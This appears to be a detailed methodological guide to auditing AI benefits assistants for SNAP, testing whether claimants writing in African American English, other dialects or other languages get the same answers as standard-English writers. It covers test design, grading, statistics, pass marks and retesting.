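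The standard English version of a test message should be as casual as the dialect version. Harvey and colleagues criticize a well-known set of paired tweets, in which crowdworkers rewrote African American English as standard English. The crowdworkers were also told to fix punctuation and remove emoticons, and some removed swear words without being asked. If a model responds worse to the original tweets, it could be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Carol's and Denise's messages have a similar problem, because Carol's is also less formal. To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester needs a third message in casual standard English.

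Asking a language model to write the dialect is cheaper but risky. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews invented by models with real ones. Real speakers used "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. The invented interviews also often mentioned single-parent homes and money trouble. Eligibility depends on household and income, so such stereotypes can change the right answer. The risk is lower when a model rewrites a given message than when it makes up a life story, but someone still has to check the result.

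Some evidence favors model-written dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American raters judged it at least as good as real African American English on coherence and on sounding like something a Black American might say. But they also saw more dialect features in GPT's version of interview speech than in the real interviews, which suggests exaggeration. Real speech contains fewer of these features than an imitator might expect. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five grammatical features in 100 five-turn excerpts and found none of them in 37.

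Software that inserts dialect features by rule, such as the Multi-VALUE program used in the Rufus audit, at least relies on linguists' records. However, it left many Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that Harvey and colleagues discarded and regenerated them. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which dialect inserted by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning tests considerably less than human rewrites of the same questions did. An audit with synthetic dialect may therefore miss problems that real speakers would have. The operator should take a failure on such a test seriously, but a pass is only weak evidence that the service answers real speakers consistently.

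### 3. Check that the facts are still there

Two reviewers should separately read each variant on its own and fill in a form. Neither should have written any of the variants or seen the assistant's replies, and at least one should speak the variant's dialect or language. The form has fields for the income, the period it covers, whether it is before tax, who lives in the home, the state, any dates and the question. If a completed form doesn't match the base scenario, the variant goes back to its writer.

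The dialect speaker should also judge whether the message sounds real. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave its annotators useful warning signs, including more dialect features than a real speaker would use at once, features used incorrectly, and text that reads like mockery.

Language models are poor at the subtle part of this check. Priest's two auditing models gave the same verdict on 84.5% of ordinary rewrites, which sounds good until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

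$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa between the two auditors was only 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both auditors passed most rewrites, so they would have agreed on about 82% of them even if their verdicts had been unrelated. A tester can use a model to find obvious errors quickly, but people should approve every variant, which is manageable for a few hundred short messages.

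### 4. Add positive controls

An assistant that ignores the facts will look consistent, so the test also needs positive controls, which are pairs of questions that should get different answers. Propel's question about someone with $10,000 in the bank works well, because the expected answer is no in Texas and yes in California. In early 2025, some models that got the Texas version right refused to answer the California version or got it wrong.

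Controls should include both small and large changes. An assistant will probably notice a wage of $9,000 a month, but a wage of $1,750 tests whether it compares the wage with the limit. Priest's controls were useful, but most were much larger changes than the $1,750 example.

The tester should also write the controls in every dialect and language. If the assistant accounts for the higher wage in Denise's wording but not in Carol's, the two women aren't getting equal treatment, even though their answers match at $1,710. Some controls should leave out a necessary fact, such as the income, to check whether the assistant asks for it.

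### 5. Repeat identical texts

To measure repeat noise, the tester resubmits identical texts in new conversations with the normal settings. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) points out that many earlier consistency tests instead reordered the answer options or changed a model's internal settings, which doesn't show how much its answers vary in ordinary use.

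She should repeat the dialect versions as well as the standard ones, since an unusual message may produce less stable answers. She should also mix the order in which she sends them. If she sends all the standard messages on Monday and all the dialect messages on Tuesday, any change caused by an update on Monday night will look like a dialect effect. She needs a fresh account, or at least an empty memory, for every conversation so one test question can't influence the next.

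### 6. Test the deployed service over several turns

Claimants use a service that adds its own instructions, document search, filters and sometimes memory to the model, and any of these can make answers differ or agree. An operator can connect its test software to the service, but outsiders often have to type the questions by hand or build a copy of it.

Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus from a public model and a set of instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from the real assistant. The copy's responses matched the original's over 90% of the time on whether they expressed uncertainty about how to answer. But the copy had no product catalog, so nobody could use it to test whether the answers were correct. A copy of a benefits assistant without the agency's documents would have the same weakness.

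Each test conversation should also continue past the first reply. In Vals AI's benchmark, models without web search met 28.2% of the experts' criteria on average when they had to answer immediately, but 52.7% when they could ask questions first. A test that stops after one message mostly measures how well the assistant guesses. It also misses cases in which Carol has to answer four questions and Denise only one.

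Conversations on this scale need a simulated claimant, usually a second language model with a list of facts. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, a benefits benchmark that uses this method. The assistant questions the simulated applicant until it decides it has enough information, then predicts whether the applicant is eligible. In a consistency audit, all variants of a scenario must use the same list of facts. The simulated claimant reveals a fact only when the assistant asks for it, and says "I don't know" if the fact isn't on the list. It's safest to have speakers of each dialect write the possible answers in advance, so that the model only chooses among them.

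A simulated claimant can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. The one in Vals AI's benchmark followed its instructions 99.89% of the time. But in one published conversation, about how long benefits stay on a card, it responded to a long reply with a neat list of five follow-up questions, which few real claimants would write. Its instructions for that conversation also included the answer, which a careless simulation could reveal to the assistant.

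*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%. With real participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. Simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of about 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. The simulated customers were also too polite, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people.

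Part of the gap between the two groups may come from participants' own mistakes or misunderstandings, which caused most of the failures the researchers examined. But benefits claimants also make mistakes, and an assistant has to handle them. The tester should use simulated claimants to run large numbers of tests and have real speakers of each dialect and language work through a smaller set of the same scenarios.

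### 7. Grade the replies and test the grader

The grader should see one reply at a time, without the claimant's message, because a grader who can't see who asked is less likely to make allowances for one of the claimants. For each reply, the grader should record every item on the material-difference checklist, such as the verdict, the deadline and the appeal route. Software can then compare the two records in each pair. Comparing each record with the expert's answer also gives the accuracy for each group.

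Full replies take longer to grade than a bare "yes" or "no", so testers often force the model to pick one. Propel does this because it is easy to automate. But real claimants don't add "Answer with only one of: YES, NO, REFUSE" to their questions, and a one-word answer can't contain a deadline or a clarifying question. In one of Propel's multiple-choice questions, a SNAP recipient asks when to report income from a new job, and the correct option is "It depends". Two full replies could both say this but disagree about what it depends on, which the claimant needs to know. Propel recognizes the problem and often removes the restriction to see why a model failed.

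Most testers will want a language model to do at least the first round of grading. Vals AI compared its grader with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and the grader and experts agreed on 80.6% of them. In the published breakdown of the disagreements, the grader was too strict 15 times and too lenient seven times.

A grader that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough for ranking models, but not for counting disagreements. If a grader misgrades a share $e$ of replies at random, two replies with the same content will get different grades with probability $2e(1-e)$. At an error rate of 5%, an assistant that never contradicts itself would appear to have a disagreement rate of 9.5%. A grader often makes the same mistake on two similar replies, which lowers the figure, but a tester can't assume this will happen if one reply is in Spanish or in much simpler words.

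The wording of the checklist also affects verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for support conversations in several forms, some of them equivalent. Six low-cost models changed their verdict between equivalent forms in 11–15% of cases. Negations caused some of the mistakes. For example, when a Korean rule said that the counselor must not end without a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the summary but still marked the rule as violated. Models from different companies also agreed less on rules in Korean (kappa 0.69) than on rules in English (0.75). A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the constructed Korean test cases.

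Han and Kim had no human grades, so they could measure how consistent the graders were but not how accurate. It still makes sense to write each checklist item as a positive statement ("The reply gives 90 days to appeal"), use one language for the checklist, and ask the grader to quote the sentence that supports its verdict.

The tester should then check the grader with planted errors. She can change 90 days to 30 in a correct reply, or delete the phone number, and see whether the grader marks the altered reply as different. People should read every pair the grader marks as different, and a random sample of the pairs it marks as the same, to find differences it missed. The tester needs the grader's error rates for each language and dialect separately.

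An operator should keep the same grader and checklist throughout the audit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% for single replies in the first version of the Vals AI benchmark and 36.6% in the revised version, although both had 459 questions. An operator who compared two such scores would think the assistant had become much worse.

### An invented audit of 300 pairs

Imagine that a tester has 300 scenarios, half of them borderline. She submits each one twice, once in casual standard English and once in a version written by speakers of African American English. People confirm the grades given to the answers. The two answers differ materially in 24 pairs, and the dialect version gets the worse answer in 17 of them and the better answer in seven. She also resubmits one version of each scenario, chosen at random, and the answer changes in nine cases.

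The disagreement rate is 24/300, or 8%, so about one claimant in 12 would have got a materially different answer if they had written the other way. The directional gap is (17 − 7)/300, or 3.3 percentage points against the dialect version.

The exact McNemar test checks whether the split between 17 and seven could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 24 pairs that differ. If the service favored neither version, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to seven is

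$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.064$$

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05, so this one isn't. The operator may be tempted to report that the audit found no significant dialect bias. That statement is true but doesn't clear the service, partly because the test ignores how many pairs differ. With the same 24 disagreements, the result depends entirely on how they split:

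| Worse for dialect | Better for dialect | Disagreement rate | Directional gap | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 8% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 17 | 7 | 8% | 3.3 points | 0.064 |
| 18 | 6 | 8% | 4 points | 0.023 |
| 24 | 0 | 8% | 8 points | under 0.001 |

Even in the first row, 24 pairs of people with the same facts got different answers.

With only 300 pairs, the test can also easily miss a real gap. If the disagreement rate really is 8%, the result is compatible with a true gap from about 0.2 points in favor of the dialect version to 6 points against it. If the true gap were 3.3 points, an audit of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time. With 600 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 34 to 14 and $p$ would be about 0.006.

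To show that a gap is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, which Priest also used. The tester decides in advance how large a gap would be tolerable, then checks whether the whole range of plausible values lies within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, this audit would fail because the range extends to 6. Priest warns against treating even a reliably small average gap as permission to deploy.

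The nine changes among the repeated texts give a repeat noise of 3%. For questions with two possible outcomes, the noise and the effect of wording add up neatly. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a favorable answer to the standard version of scenario $i$, and $q_i$ the chance for the dialect version. If each answer is an independent draw, the expected disagreement rate is

$$D = N + \text{average of } (p_i - q_i)^2$$

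where $N$ is the repeat noise averaged over both versions. Here 8% = 3% + 5%. The 5% could come from 15 scenarios in which the dialect always reverses the answer, or from 60 in which it changes the chance of a favorable answer by 50 points. Resubmitting those scenarios several more times would show which. The split is only approximate, because nine changes in 300 are compatible with true noise of anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%.

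The 8% also depends on the tester's choice of scenarios. If 21 of the disagreements came from the 150 borderline scenarios and three from the other 150, the rates are 14% and 2%. If only a fifth of real questions are borderline, the rate for ordinary use is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 2%, or 4.4%. She should report both this figure and the 14%, because the average alone would understate the risk to people near the limit.

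Finally, she should read the 17 replies that were worse for the dialect version. If the AI misread "stay" as a temporary visit in ten of them, the operator has a specific fault to fix, whatever the value of $p$.

### When no pairs differ

A test that finds no disagreements only puts an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no disagreements in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-r)^n$. With 300 pairs, this chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as $3/n$.

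With a limit of one percent, a service that handles 50,000 conversations a month could still give answers that depend on the user's wording in 500 of them. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test.

The same rule applies to the check on the grader. If people read 100 of the pairs the grader marked as the same and find no missed differences, up to 3% of all such pairs could still contain one.

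### Clustering, multiple comparisons and small groups

These calculations treat the 300 pairs as independent, which is reasonable only if they come from 300 different scenarios. A tester might instead write ten variants each of 30 scenarios. If the assistant misunderstands one of the rules involved, all ten variants of that scenario may fail together. For $n$ pairs in clusters of $m$, the equivalent number of independent pairs is roughly

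$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a cluster go together. With ten variants per scenario and $\rho = 0.5$, 300 pairs are worth only about 55, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.5% instead of 1%. The Rufus result on the missing verb has this weakness. It rests on 144 prompts, but each original question appeared in 24 versions, so they probably came from about six questions.

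The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. Software draws whole scenarios at random, with all their variants, until it has a new sample of the original size, then repeats this thousands of times and records how much the result varies. Priest resampled whole complaints this way, and De Timmerman and colleagues resampled whole conversation excerpts. Writers form clusters too. If one person writes all 300 dialect versions, the audit mostly tests how the assistant responds to that person's writing, so it needs several writers.

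Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the service has no bias and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each one would need a $p$ below 0.0025. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Harvey and colleagues used, as did Priest, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

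Both corrections also make real problems easier to miss, and an operator could abuse this by adding comparisons until nothing is significant. The tester should therefore write down the few main comparisons she will make before collecting any data. She can test other suspicious results on new scenarios, as Priest did with new complaints.

Small groups of questions, such as those about denials, need deliberate sampling. If no answers differ in 14 pairs about denials, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 21% because it's less exact for small samples.) Combining the 14 pairs with hundreds of easier ones doesn't improve the estimate for denials, since the combined rate mostly reflects the easier questions.

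A model can also pass separate tests for race and gender and still treat a particular combination of the two unfairly, as Boufaied and colleagues note. Seshadri and colleagues' experiment found a combined effect for age and dialect. The success rate was 11 points lower for speakers of African American English overall, but 19 points lower among people aged 55 and over. Only 22 people were in the older African American group, so the size of that gap is uncertain. An agency that serves many older claimants should recruit enough of them to measure the gap.

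### Leaked test questions

A test is much less useful if the assistant's developers have already used its questions. They may have tuned the instructions until the assistant answered those particular questions correctly, or the model may have been trained on them. Propel published its 25 sample questions for others to build on. Vals AI uses its 230 test questions only for published results. Anyone can download the SNAP_scenarios dataset by Gosciak and colleagues if they agree to share their contact details.

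Leaked test questions usually make an assistant look better than it is, but they can also create a false dialect gap. A model that has memorized the answer to the published standard version may get that version right but fail the new dialect version because it has trouble with the rule rather than with the dialect.

An agency can write its own scenarios and withhold some of them from the team that builds the assistant. If it borrows public scenarios, it should change the details, such as raising a wage from $1,710 to $1,722, and have the expert work out the answer again. The deployed service also logs the test conversations, so the tester should label them to prevent anyone from later using them as examples for improving the assistant.

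## Setting the pass mark and retesting

The invented audit of 300 pairs found a disagreement rate of 8%, repeat noise of 3% and a directional gap of 3.3 points against the dialect version. No statute sets a pass mark, so the agency has to decide for itself what results are good enough to launch. It should do so before the results come in, because a team due to launch in two weeks will find almost any result acceptable.

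### No variation beyond repeat noise

Under the strictest standard, differences in claimants' wording must cause no more disagreement between answers than repeating an identical question does. This standard follows directly from the principle of equal treatment, and applying it doesn't require estimating the cost of errors. The audited service fails because its disagreement rate is 8% for reworded questions, well above the 3% for identical ones.

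Erratic assistants pass this standard more easily. An assistant that gives different answers on 20% of matched pairs passes if its repeat noise is also 20%, but one with a 1.5% disagreement rate and 0.5% repeat noise fails.

No finite test can show that rewording a question adds no disagreement at all. If the true rate of disagreement is 3% both when a question is repeated word for word and when it is reworded, an audit of 300 scenarios measures the difference between the two rates only to within about 2.7 percentage points. Narrowing that to one point takes about 2,200 scenarios. The agency therefore has to set a tolerance, which amounts to a fixed ceiling. Comparing the two rates is more useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether to work on the assistant's handling of wording or on its randomness.

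### The four-fifths rule

The 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The rule is simple and employment lawyers know it well, so people often suggest it for AI systems.

The four-fifths rule is far too lenient for matched questions. If an assistant answers 90% of standard English messages correctly, its accuracy on dialect messages could fall to 72%, which is four-fifths of 90%, and it would still pass. The gap looks much larger if the tester counts errors instead, because the same assistant gets 10% of standard messages wrong and 28% of dialect messages, nearly three times as many. The rule also detects no difference when answers change in opposite directions and the changes cancel out.

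The tolerance makes more sense in hiring, where two groups of applicants can differ in qualifications. In a matched pair the facts are identical, so they can't explain a gap. The rule has some use for live conversations, where the facts differ. If 30% of English conversations end with a suggestion to apply but 20% of Spanish ones do, the ratio is two-thirds, and someone should investigate why.

### No worse than human staff

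A claimant who can't use the assistant will probably phone the office. If the office is less consistent than the assistant, withholding the assistant until it is perfectly consistent leaves her worse off. This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but it depends on how consistent the office is, and the published evidence on human offices doesn't measure this.

Several experiments sent officials the same enquiry under different names. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, emailed 1,017 American public housing authorities to ask how to apply and how long the waiting list was. The authorities answered 57.5% of the emails with white names, 60.7% of those with Black names and about 53% of those with Hispanic names. The gap between white and Hispanic names could be due to chance. Replies to Hispanic names were also 20 percentage points less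 likely to greet the sender by name, but FORRT's catalog of replications, in an entry of the same title, records a later attempt that did not find this difference in friendliness.

Larger experiments did find gaps in reply rates. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) wrote to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States, and the reply rate was almost 4 percentage points lower for Black-sounding names. *Discrimination in Universal Social Programs?* (2023) covered more than 18,000 German child care centers and found a gap of 4.4 percentage points for parents with migrant names.

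*Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (Hemker and Rink, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment for a benefits assistant, in which emails were sent to all German welfare offices. Reply rates did not differ detectably by name, but people with non-German names got answers of significantly lower quality, which could put them off applying. According to The Local, the emails asked which documents an application for unemployment benefit needed, so a worse answer could easily be a material difference. The problem seemed more pronounced in offices run by local governments than in national ones, so an agency can't assume that an average from other offices describes its own.

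These experiments are seriously limited as a benchmark for an assistant. Einstein and Glick sent each authority a single email, so their results show a directional gap but not a disagreement rate, which is how often the same clerk would have given Denise and Carol different answers. The experiments also varied names, while language models seem to respond more to dialect. And roughly 43% of the emails to housing authorities got no reply, so an assistant that answers everyone would have a better response rate even if its answers were bad.

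Disability appeals give a better idea of how much officials disagree. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual rates ran from 6% to 95%. In one office, one judge allowed 91% and another allowed 21%. The agency normally assigns cases in rotation, so a claimant's result can depend on which judge is next.

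Some of this spread comes from differences between regions and their claimants. *Social Security Disability* (2017), by GAO, Congress's audit office, adjusted for these differences using decisions from 2007 to 2015. A typical claim's chance of success still differed by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the top of the range (the 95th percentile) and one near the bottom (the 5th), so at least 46% of typical claims would come out differently before those two judges. If the judges' rates follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ by about 16 points on average.

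That would be a very generous pass mark for an assistant. Judges in disability appeals must weigh conflicting medical evidence, whereas Denise's question only requires comparing two numbers. At most, the judges are a benchmark for questions that call for judgment, such as good cause. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that reviewers found the outlying judges' decisions generally accurate. "Accurate" here means that the evidence supported the decision and the judge made no serious legal error, and two opposite decisions can both meet that test.

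For SNAP, people usually cite the payment error rate, which USDA (2026) put at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) breaks this down into overpayments of 9.28% of benefit dollars and underpayments of 1.33%. Because these rates are shares of benefit dollars, they don't show that staff get one case in ten wrong or that an assistant with 90% accuracy is just as good.

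The rate doesn't support that comparison. It is a share of dollars, and it includes mistakes that claimants made. In fiscal year 2026 it excluded errors of up to $58 a month, the amount of Denise's entire benefit. Most importantly, it covers only households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out eligible people whom the office turned away. USDA tracks those errors in a separate case and procedural error rate. In the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table for fiscal year 2024, this rate was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia. But it also counts procedural faults such as defective notices, so it doesn't show what share of eligible applicants either state refused.

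An agency can get a much better comparator by testing its own phone line with its audit scenarios. Callers read out the two variants of each scenario on different days, and the tester grades the staff's answers with the same checklist. One hundred scenarios take 200 calls, which is a lot of work but reasonable before a statewide launch. If the assistant does worse than the phone line, the agency shouldn't launch it. Doing better than a bad phone line proves little. The nonprofit caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment got only 49% of the hard SNAP questions right without help, and Carol can't be expected to accept a wrong refusal because a clerk might have made the same mistake.

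### A ceiling weighted by harm

The remaining option is to set limits based on how the errors affect people. Suppose the audited service answers 600,000 questions a year, each from a different person. Its disagreement rate in ordinary use was 4.4%, after allowing for how rare borderline questions are. When the answers in a matched pair differ and only one can be right, one of the two claimants is worse off. About 2.2% of people, or 13,200 a year, therefore get a materially worse answer than another wording or attempt would have given them.

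The table divides them by type of error. All the figures are invented.

| Error | People a year | Share who act on it | Who corrects it | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible person told to apply | 5,600 | 60% | The office, by refusing | $30 of time | $100,800 |
| Wrong list of documents | 3,800 | 50% | The office, by asking again | $50 of time and delay | $95,000 |
| Eligible person told she doesn't qualify | 3,000 | 40% | Nobody | $900 of benefits | $1,080,000 |
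| Appeal deadline missing or wrong | 800 | 30% | Nobody | $900 of benefits | $216,000 |

The errors that nobody corrects make up 29% of the worse answers but 87% of the loss. If the operator halves the other errors, the number of worse answers falls by 36% and the loss by less than 7%. If it halves only the wrong "you don't qualify" answers, the number falls by 11% and the loss by 36%. A single limit on the disagreement rate would therefore encourage the operator to make the first repair, even though the second prevents more of the loss.

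The agency can turn the table into a pass mark by working backward from the number of people it will accept losing benefits. Suppose 60,000 of the questions come from people who qualify and ask whether they do. The service wrongly turns away 3,000 of them (5%), and 1,200 of those give up. If the agency decides that no more than 300 people a year should lose benefits this way, the error rate has to fall to 1.25%. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs to run 240 representative scenarios with no failures, or about 380 with one failure.

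This limit should cover every eligible person whom the assistant turns away. The figure of 13,200 excludes people who would get the wrong answer however they worded the question, and they lose just as much.

The main objection is that the weights are a matter of opinion. Measuring losses in dollars gives a claimant with a $58 benefit less weight than one with a $248 benefit, though she may need the money just as badly. Counting months without benefits avoids this. An agency could also adjust the weights until its assistant passes, which is a reason to publish them before testing and to let claimants' advocates comment. A total can hide that most of the harm falls on one group, so the directional gap needs its own limit. A limit on the number of people also needs a limit on the rate. With the same mix of questions, an agency that answers only 20,000 a year could keep its losses to 300 people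 while turning away more than a third of the eligible people who ask.

Despite these problems, harm-weighted ceilings are the best basis for a pass mark. A specification might allow the assistant to turn away at most 1% of eligible people, give a wrong or missing appeal deadline in at most 0.5% of the answers that need one, and give inconsistent answers to at most 3% of paired questions about clear rules. For good-cause questions, the limit could be the rate at which the agency's own staff disagree. These numbers are only illustrations, and the strict ones take many tests to prove, such as about 600 scenarios with no failures for a 0.5% limit.

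### What SNAP's own ceilings show

From October 2027, fixed thresholds for payment error rates will determine what share of SNAP benefit costs each state pays. A state with an error rate below 6% will pay nothing. The share rises to 5% at an error rate of 6%, 10% at 8%, and 15% at 10%. States with rates of 13.33% or more get a temporary delay. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and so lost its chance of that delay. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it may owe about $100 million. At 2025 error rates, 35 states would have to pay.

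Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that the rates come from small samples of cases. A typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, but the middle tiers are only 2 points wide. If Arkansas's estimate for 2023 had been exactly right, a new sample would have put the state in the 10% tier half the time, the 15% tier 37% of the time and the 5% tier 11% of the time.

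A consistency audit has the same weakness. A disagreement rate of 8% in 300 pairs is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 12%. If the ceiling is 10%, the service passes when judged by the estimate but fails when judged by the upper end of the range. An older SNAP penalty, which still exists, uses the lower end. This gives states the benefit of the doubt, which is fair when deciding whether to fine them. For a launch decision, the agency should use the upper end, because a mistaken pass harms claimants.

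SNAP's ceilings also leave out wrongful refusals. Bergh and Rosenbaum of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which wants Congress to repeal the cost shift, argue that some states have reduced their errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. An operator under pressure to reduce wrong answers could likewise have the assistant send more people to the phone line, so the pass mark must also include the minimum answer rate.

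### Shared and scattered errors

The expected number of people misled is the same whether the errors come from one model that serves everyone or are scattered among hundreds of clerks. People who think the model's errors are worse need a reason other than the number misled.

One good argument is that a second opinion doesn't help when a model makes the same error every time. If each clerk is wrong 10% of the time, independently, a claimant who asks two clerks gets two wrong answers only 1% of the time. If a model is always wrong about a rule, asking again only makes her more certain of the wrong answer. Her caseworker can't help much either if the caseworker's tool runs on the same model. A shared error can also affect many claimants at once. If the assistant misses the October change in the income limit, it can turn away everyone whose income falls between the old limit and the new one.

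But a shared error is easier to find and repair. It is unclear from the Supreme Court's account of Hansen's case how many other people Don Connelly gave the same outdated rule. An agency can correct a model in a day and search the logs for people who got the wrong answer. Human errors can also be shared, as when a bad training manual misleads a whole office.

Whether a faulty model does more harm than clerks' mistakes depends mostly on how long the fault lasts. Suppose the model misleads 1,000 people a month, while clerks mislead 100 a month and nobody notices their mistakes. Over a year the clerks mislead 1,200 people. The model does less harm than that if the agency finds its fault within about five weeks, and more if it takes longer. An agency that doesn't retest should therefore worry more about the model's shared error than about the clerks' mistakes.

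### When to retest

A pass applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test, so the agency should keep a regression set, a fixed collection of scenarios and variants that it reruns after every change. Some changes need extra tests.

| Change | Tests to add to the regression set |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full audit, including dialects, languages and repeats |
| New instructions, filters or search settings | Refusals, referrals and clarifying questions |
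| New or edited source document | Every scenario that depends on the document |
| New law or yearly figures | Incomes just above and below both the old and new limits |

A supplier may update a hosted model without telling anyone. The contract should fix the model version where possible, and running a few dozen test questions a day will show whether something has changed anyway.

For figures that change every year, the agency should test the assistant before the new figures take effect. An assistant that has both years' income tables should use the right one for each date, including when someone asks in September about applying in October.

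The tester should compare the new answers with the old ones scenario by scenario, as well as comparing average accuracy. With repeat noise of 3%, about nine of 300 answers will change even if the update had no effect. Sixteen or more would change by chance only about 2% of the time, so sixteen changes is a reasonable threshold for stopping the release. A new error on an appeal deadline or a wrongful "you don't qualify" deserves a closer look even if it is the only change.

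The regression set covers only problems somebody has already thought of, so people also need to read live conversations. Reading a random sample finds rare faults slowly. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and reviewers read 100 a week, they need about 30 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the fault always ends in "you don't qualify", and a tenth of all conversations end that way, reviewers who read only those conversations would need about three weeks for the same chance. They should still read some conversations with other endings, because otherwise they would never see a wrong "you qualify".

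The tester can turn a live question into a matched pair by removing the personal details, rewriting the message in another style and submitting both versions. Using live questions keeps the test up to date with what people are asking.

### People who already got the wrong answer

Correcting the assistant doesn't help people who have already given up on applying. Suppose it kept using the old $1,696 limit for the first 12 days of October. The agency should search the logs from those days for people living alone who gave an income above $1,696 and up to $1,729 and got a negative answer, then do the same for larger households with their own limits. It should search by the facts people gave and the answer they got, because the model will have worded the error in many ways.

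People whose deadlines have not yet passed come first. The message to them should admit the mistake, give the right answer, explain how to apply or appeal, and include a copy of the original conversation. It should be in the same language as that conversation. Whether a claimant can recover benefits from the date of the wrong answer depends on the remedies for misinformation, but the copy saves her from having to prove what the assistant told her.

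Many users will have left no contact details, so the agency can put a notice on its website and in the assistant, and ask food banks and legal aid offices to pass it on. If the logs show that the assistant misled 400 people and the agency can reach only 150, it should publish both numbers. The agency should then add the question that exposed the fault to its regression set, in several wordings and with incomes above and below the limit.

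## Designing the service so that answers agree

An agency whose assistant misses its pass mark has to change the service. It usually rents the model and can't retrain it, but it controls almost everything around the model, including the text that goes in, the documents supplied with that text and the parts of the reply that ordinary software writes. It should first check where the disagreement comes from, because fixing one source does little to fix another. In the invented audit, 3 of the 8 percentage points of disagreement came from repeat noise and 5 from wording.

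### Withholding profiles and earlier chats

The service usually sends the model more than the claimant's message. It may attach her name, her account profile, notes from old conversations and everything she has typed in the current one. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, results could differ by up to 50 percentage points depending on which conversation came before, so the simplest remedy is to leave this material out.

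GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses earlier messages to interpret new questions. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats when they change the subject, because this will "make your answers more accurate". That only helps people who have read the advice. A service could instead clear the chat automatically when the topic changes, keeping only a short list of confirmed facts, such as the user's wage and household size.

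Withholding too much information from the model causes errors. If Carol is 61, the gross income test doesn't apply to her household, so a service that hides her age may wrongly turn her away. A policy expert should list the facts each type of question needs, and the service should pass only those to the model. Facts from an old profile may be out of date, so the service should show them to the claimant and ask whether they are still true. Removing Carol's name still leaves her dialect in the wording of her question.

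### Asking for missing facts

Two claimants with the same circumstances often get different answers because one left out a fact. A clarifying question fixes this if the service then has the same facts about both.

The best evidence on clarifying questions is Public Benefits Bench, which Vals AI built with SNAP policy experts. It has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and background facts that the simulated claimant supplies during the conversation, such as the size of the bonus. The experts validated a list of points that a reliable response should contain, 2,931 in total, and a model's score is the share of these points it covers. Twelve models answered the 230 test questions under four conditions:

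| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone raised the average by 24.5 points and web search alone by 4.5. Every model gained at least 18 points from conversation, but two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly worse with web search.

The figures probably overstate the value of asking questions. The grader reads the whole conversation, so a model that replies several times has more chances to mention each point. The simulated claimant's notes also sometimes contain parts of the answer. These flaws probably don't explain the whole gain, because many of the questions can't be answered properly without the missing facts. However, the benchmark measures accuracy, not whether two wordings lead to the same answer.

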